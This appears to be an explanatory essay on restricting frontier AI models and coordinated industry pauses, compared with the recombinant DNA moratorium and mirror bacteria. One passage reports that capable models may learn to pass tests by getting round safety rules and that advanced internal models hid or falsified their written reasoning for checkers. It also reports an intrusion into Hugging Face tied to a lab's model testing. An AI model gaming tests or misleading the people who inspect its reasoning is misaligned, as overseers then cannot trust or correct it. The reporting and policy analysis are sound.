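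OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would have preferred not to, so it did not forgo anything. Anthropic's withdrawal in June was not its own choice either, but it showed that a company can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own servers.

### Late 2026

Anthropic has since replaced its fixed list of partners with an application process. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work. It moved the Glasswing partners into one of these tiers.

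Anthropic has become more cautious about releasing models to the general public. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required, according to the essay quoted by Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This hold is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining, and customers can still use the existing models, as Rojas notes. Amodei tied the end of the hold to better classifiers rather than a date, and Anthropic will judge for itself when they are good enough, as it did in June.

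The hold does not stop Anthropic from having stronger models than the public has. In August it disclosed "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was not slowing its overall AI development. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against its intentions in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

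*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

Some of the reasons for limiting access are technical. During reinforcement learning, a more capable model may learn to pass its tests by getting round its safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it.

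Employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve these problems. Others want the companies to keep future frontier models internal permanently, or to stop training new ones. Several fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining.

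Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many" does not indicate what share of the staff they represent. But they are better placed than outsiders to know what the unreleased models do. Both companies have held models back this autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, so the worry extends beyond a few dissenters.

### Does restriction protect the public?

The Hugging Face break-in in July is the best evidence that a lab's internal use of a model can harm outsiders. One of the two OpenAI models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI then switched off the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Limiting who could use the model did not protect Hugging Face, because no user had asked for the attack.

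Critics also object that restriction concentrates power. A company that keeps its best model can use it to do science or write software while everyone else has to use a weaker one. Mills describes a proposal under which AI companies would keep their frontier models private and sell products made with them. A few executives would then decide which fields benefit and on what terms. Glasswing raised a milder version of this problem because Anthropic chose the first partners, most of which were very large American companies. Smaller software makers had to defend themselves with older tools.

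The case for restricting access is that defenders need a head start. If everyone gets a tool like Mythos on the same day, an attacker needs to find only one useful flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them. The programmer Simon Willison accepted this argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

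Supporters of restriction should judge it by how many serious flaws defenders patched before attackers could get a similar model. The total number of flaws found is much less useful, and even a patch protects only the people who install it. By this measure, Glasswing did well for Firefox and poorly for open-source software, where maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious reported flaws by 22 May. If a wave of attacks used flaws that the partners already knew about, that would be evidence that the head start was too short or badly used.

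Critics would point to accidents with internal models, a growing gap between internal and public models, and dangers that outsiders learned of only after harm had occurred. The independent evaluators working inside Anthropic come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Johnson. Good reports from them could answer part of the critics' case by making unreleased models less hidden, although Anthropic would still decide who benefits from those models.

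The argument about defenders strongly supports a restriction like the one in April, which was meant to be temporary and gave the model to people who could fix software. It gives much less support to keeping a model inside the company indefinitely, because software makers then cannot use it to search their code and may still have to defend against it if it escapes.

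## Agreeing with rivals to stop

A company that keeps its best model to itself cannot stop a rival from building a similar one. OpenAI built a model similar to Mythos Preview within three months of it. If the rival also agrees to stop, the delay no longer depends on the first company's lead over it, and lasts until the agreement ends or someone outside it catches up. Stopping also costs each company less, because neither loses customers to the other.

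A lab that refuses alone can keep its reasons vague and change its mind later. Rivals who want to rely on each other have to settle more:

- what work they will stop, defined closely enough that everyone would recognise a breach;
- who has to take part;
- how each can check on the others;
- what a party loses by breaking the agreement;
- when the stop ends, and who decides.

Biologists have tried this twice with work that many of them wanted to do.

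### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In April 1974, three years after he put off his own experiment, Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had asked for advice on the hazards of joining DNA from different species. The group answered with an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July.

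In a letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere not to start two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or similar DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which would put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they only urged caution. They wanted the stop to last until scientists had tried to assess the hazards, and they called for an international meeting to discuss them.

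The eleven people who signed included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the simplest method. Their signatures made the request more credible, because the people with the best chance of doing the experiments first were agreeing not to do them.

Berg (1995) recalled that many scientists objected to the ban, the reasons for it and the way the group had announced it. He nevertheless wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same words. Berg had organised the moratorium himself, and because nobody inspected laboratories, a quiet breach could have gone unnoticed. But a scientist would have gained little from a breach, because publishing the results would have exposed him.

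About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Three working groups had prepared assessments of plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from animals and other complex organisms. According to *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the meeting's statement, a central question was whether to end the pause. The participants decided that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

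The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos says the participants began to set guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability (cited in Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, MIT Technology Review). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and hardly anyone discussed the people outside science whom the technology would affect.

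The NIH issued formal rules in June 1976 that sorted experiments by risk and set the containment for each. Researchers who wanted NIH money had to follow them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization worked on guidelines for Western Europe from 1975. The full voluntary stop had to last only about seven months, and funders had taken over much of the enforcement within two years.

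### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. DNA is built from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which RAND published in November, says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

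In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. The foundation then awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. Glass noted that no immunologist had attended the meeting.

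Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, became worried as he read about how such a microbe might spread. In February 2022, he described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists about it, and none could reassure him. A larger group then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the danger. It included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared one of the 2019 grants. She came to believe the risk was real, and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised it first.

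In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, backed by a 299-page technical report. In the warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria and that most had at first doubted the danger.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a microbe built from mirror-image molecules might multiply in the body without setting off a normal defence. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

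Engineers could make the first strain of mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. But once that strain existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The expected benefits were also small, because chemists can make mirror-image drugs without them.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on mirror-image drugs or on most research into synthetic cells.

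#### Support and dissent

Much of the scientific establishment has backed the main recommendation. Scientists discussed the risks at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and planned another for Singapore in autumn 2026. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concluded that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits, but that mirror molecules are worth pursuing.

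Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that they would compete badly with natural bacteria and probably not survive well. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported another scientist's complaint that the warning included too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs available. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, although the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. The best way to narrow the dispute seems to be testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which researchers could do without making a mirror organism.

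The most organised dissent came from Japan, where researchers developed a key tool for building synthetic cells. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two scientific meetings there. At one, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells that researchers could control, such as fragile artificial cells kept in a laboratory. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, argued that an escaped mirror bacterium could not pick up useful genes from natural life and would therefore adapt slowly. Others warned that rules on new technologies are hard to remove later, as the history of genetically modified crops suggests. Most researchers also resisted any red line that might cover their own work.

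That resistance matters most for the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, wants to continue because mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently. Almost everyone can accept a ban on the finished organism, which nobody is close to making, but a ban on mirror ribosomes would end current projects at particular laboratories.

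#### The position in 2026

No formal international moratorium existed when Ireland wrote in February. Since July, US policy has barred federal money for making mirror organisms, but it does not bind private or foreign laboratories. The scientists behind the warning told Ireland they did not think anyone was still actively pursuing mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Both accounts may be right, since a laboratory can keep a distant goal without working on it.

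Pressure on the agreement will probably grow as the technology gets closer. The scientists who gave up the goal of making a mirror organism in 2024 lost a project they found exciting, but nobody was yet offering them large sums to continue. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organism is safely contained.

### Why biologists found it easier

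The table compares the two biological cases with frontier AI.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work | A modest number of laboratories, with the leading ones among the signatories | Nobody yet; some laboratories can make parts | Several American companies, with Chinese ones months behind |
| Profit | No practical use yet | At least a decade away | Large sales already |
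| Who would suffer from an accident | Laboratory staff first, then perhaps the public | Potentially everyone | Potentially everyone, but developers disagree about the odds |
| Who pays for the work | Mostly public funders | Public funders and foundations | Investors and customers |
| What would break the agreement | Two named types of experiment | Making a mirror organism; the earlier steps are disputed | Nothing agreed |
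| When the stop ends | After an assessment and a conference | If strong evidence shows it is safe | Nothing agreed |

The small number of capable laboratories helped in 1974 because the people who signed the letter could influence most of the others. There are also few leading AI companies, so their number alone does not explain why they have no agreement.

Profit is a bigger difference. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the moratorium, and he might have found the letter harder to sign if he had already had investors. An AI company that stops gives up sales it could make this year. According to Axios, about a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends partly on hopes for AI, so a long pause would also hurt people who have never worked for an AI company.

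A shared danger makes agreement easier when nobody expects to escape it. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as its enemies. Many AI developers also fear a catastrophe that would affect everyone, but each may still have a reason to race if it believes that its own system would be safer than a rival's and that building it first would bring great power.

Public funders can end most academic projects without a new law by refusing a grant, as biology's funders did. Frontier AI has no comparable funder. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked for a six-month pause, but companies sped up, as the artist Ai Hasegawa reminded one of the Japanese meetings.

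Biologists at the same meeting cited the ban on human cloning as a rare international ban that has lasted. They thought it had lasted partly because cloning has limited benefits. Frontier AI has much larger benefits, so an agreement has a better chance if it covers a narrow activity, such as fully automated AI research, and leaves people free to use existing models.

### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint stop by AI companies dates from September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

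1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, limits access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, possibly with outside help.
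5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

If this plan had been in force in April 2026, with hacking skill as a trigger, Anthropic would have stopped work on Mythos Preview and similar models, and OpenAI would have had to stop work on whatever became GPT-5.6. Software makers would have had longer to prepare. But a strict pause on release would also have prevented Project Glasswing, so a workable plan would need an exception for defenders.

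Companies would also have to agree on which models count as "similar" and where to set the danger threshold, both of which Alaga and Schuett leave open. Anthropic has revised its own threshold for AI research several times, and agreeing on one with competitors would be harder. A pause can also end with a sudden jump in capabilities if researchers keep improving their methods while large training runs are on hold.

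Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause among companies. In the weakest, companies pause voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they sign a contract with penalties, though a rich company could break it and pay the penalty. A shared auditor could instead test every company's models and tell all the companies when a model fails. The law could also require the pause. Alaga and Schuett think the auditor is the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, but they think governments should eventually require pauses by law.

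#### Competition law

Two companies that agree to keep a product off the market can look like a cartel, even if they do so because they fear the product. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits those that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence for an anticompetitive agreement.

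Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the risk of breaking competition law. Each company could publish its own promise to pause without discussing it with the others, much as Anthropic has promised to match competitors' safeguards in some circumstances. An auditor could announce a failed test so that rivals never exchange commercial secrets. Companies could also ask competition authorities for advice first. Alaga and Schuett are not competition lawyers and recommend getting a formal legal opinion. They also note that governments have exempted other industries from competition law for matters of public importance.

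These workarounds make an agreement legally safer but weaker. A company that is not allowed to discuss its plans with a rival cannot easily agree with it on when both will stop or what each will do if the other cheats. An auditor can partly make up for this, which is another reason to use one rather than make a private deal.

### The July petition and the September statements

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. The following month, employees of competing companies made a joint request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

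They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

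The petition is good evidence that many people inside the companies think a coordinated slowdown may become necessary, but much weaker evidence that their employers would accept one, because signing it did not commit anyone to stopping anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that laboratories should themselves start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

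The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies went further in September with new commitments, discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (14 September 2026). These have not so far led to a joint stop. The White House Accord that followed two weeks later covers only oversight within each company. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had delayed their next large models, but neither is known to have made its delay depend on the other's.

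Investors and many policymakers oppose a slowdown because they fear its economic cost and the loss of America's lead over China. Others, including the AI Futures Project, object that the companies are asking for too little. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, also signed, but warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

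### What a rival can check today

The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical tools for pacing, and checking is a large part of what is missing. Some promises are already easy to verify:

| Promise | Who can check it now |
|---|---|
| We have not released the model | Anyone |
| The model we released is the one the auditors tested | An auditor with access to both versions |
| We have not started a large training run | Employees, and evaluators who can see records of chip use |
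| We have not trained a model secretly somewhere else | Nobody, with much confidence |

Testing a model before release doesn't guarantee that the company will release the same version. Alaga and Schuett point out that outside evaluators tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI later released. An auditor can check for this by comparing the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or by comparing hashes of their weights, but must repeat the check whenever the company updates the model.

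Training is harder to check from outside. A rival can locate a large data centre, but it cannot tell from the building whether the chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause, but this would not work on a developer that owns its data centres. Future chips might run only models that carry an auditor's digital signature.

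For now, the most realistic check is an evaluator inside each company who tells the other companies only whether that company has kept its promise. METR's work at Anthropic comes close to this. Staff are another safeguard, because researchers often move between the leading companies and a large secret training run would need many of them. An American company would probably struggle to hide such a run for long, but this safeguard is unreliable in countries where employees cannot safely speak up.

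### Replacing trust with law

A law can supply most of what a private agreement lacks. It applies to every company in the country, including those that would never have signed an agreement, and it can give inspectors access and set penalties. It also removes much of the competition-law problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with each other.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would do some of this. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

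| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power | Limits on the pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that models must meet before internal or external use | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | None reported |

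The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an enforceable agreement to slow down. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which could include computing power. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It could probably also impose a wait similar to the 60–90 days Amodei has proposed. Because the bill covers internal use, a company could not avoid the rules by keeping its model private.

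The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the bill in December, the delayed measures would not have applied until mid-2028, and Anthropic says it has already met its own threshold for automated AI research.

None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It has one Republican sponsor, making it the only bipartisan bill of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its cosponsors. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised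 version.

Congress has been slow even with less ambitious proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but neither proposal had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the new bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

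### Objections to a joint stop

The most obvious objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. A year-long pause might delay medical discoveries by about a year, which would harm patients who could have used them. The harm would be much smaller if the pause covered only automated AI research or the largest new models, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. There would still be some harm, and a regulator should have to estimate it before extending a pause.

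China is the hardest problem for an American law. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that China would catch up during a pause was overblown. They expected any pause to be short and export controls to limit China's supply of chips, and they thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. The last point is out of date, since Chinese companies now release strong models that anyone can download. With a lead of perhaps 6 to 12 months, the United States could probably pause for a few months and stay ahead, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

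Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States approach China about mirror life before either country suspects the other of building it. They argue that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This advice is harder to follow with AI, because the two countries are already competing and the United States restricts China's access to chips. Secrecy would make an AI agreement just as fragile, since each side would assume the other was cheating.

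Smaller developers have reason to fear that a joint stop would protect the leading companies. A leader could exaggerate a danger to halt its rivals' work, and a company that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Large companies can also afford licences, audits and lobbyists more easily than start-ups. Open tests and protection for whistleblowers would make it riskier for a company to raise a false alarm. The original FRONTIER Act would also have varied its requirements by developer size. The concern about protecting leading companies is strongest when they make a private agreement and choose the test, the auditor and the date work resumes, and weaker when a public regulator is in charge, provided the companies it regulates do not end up writing its rules.
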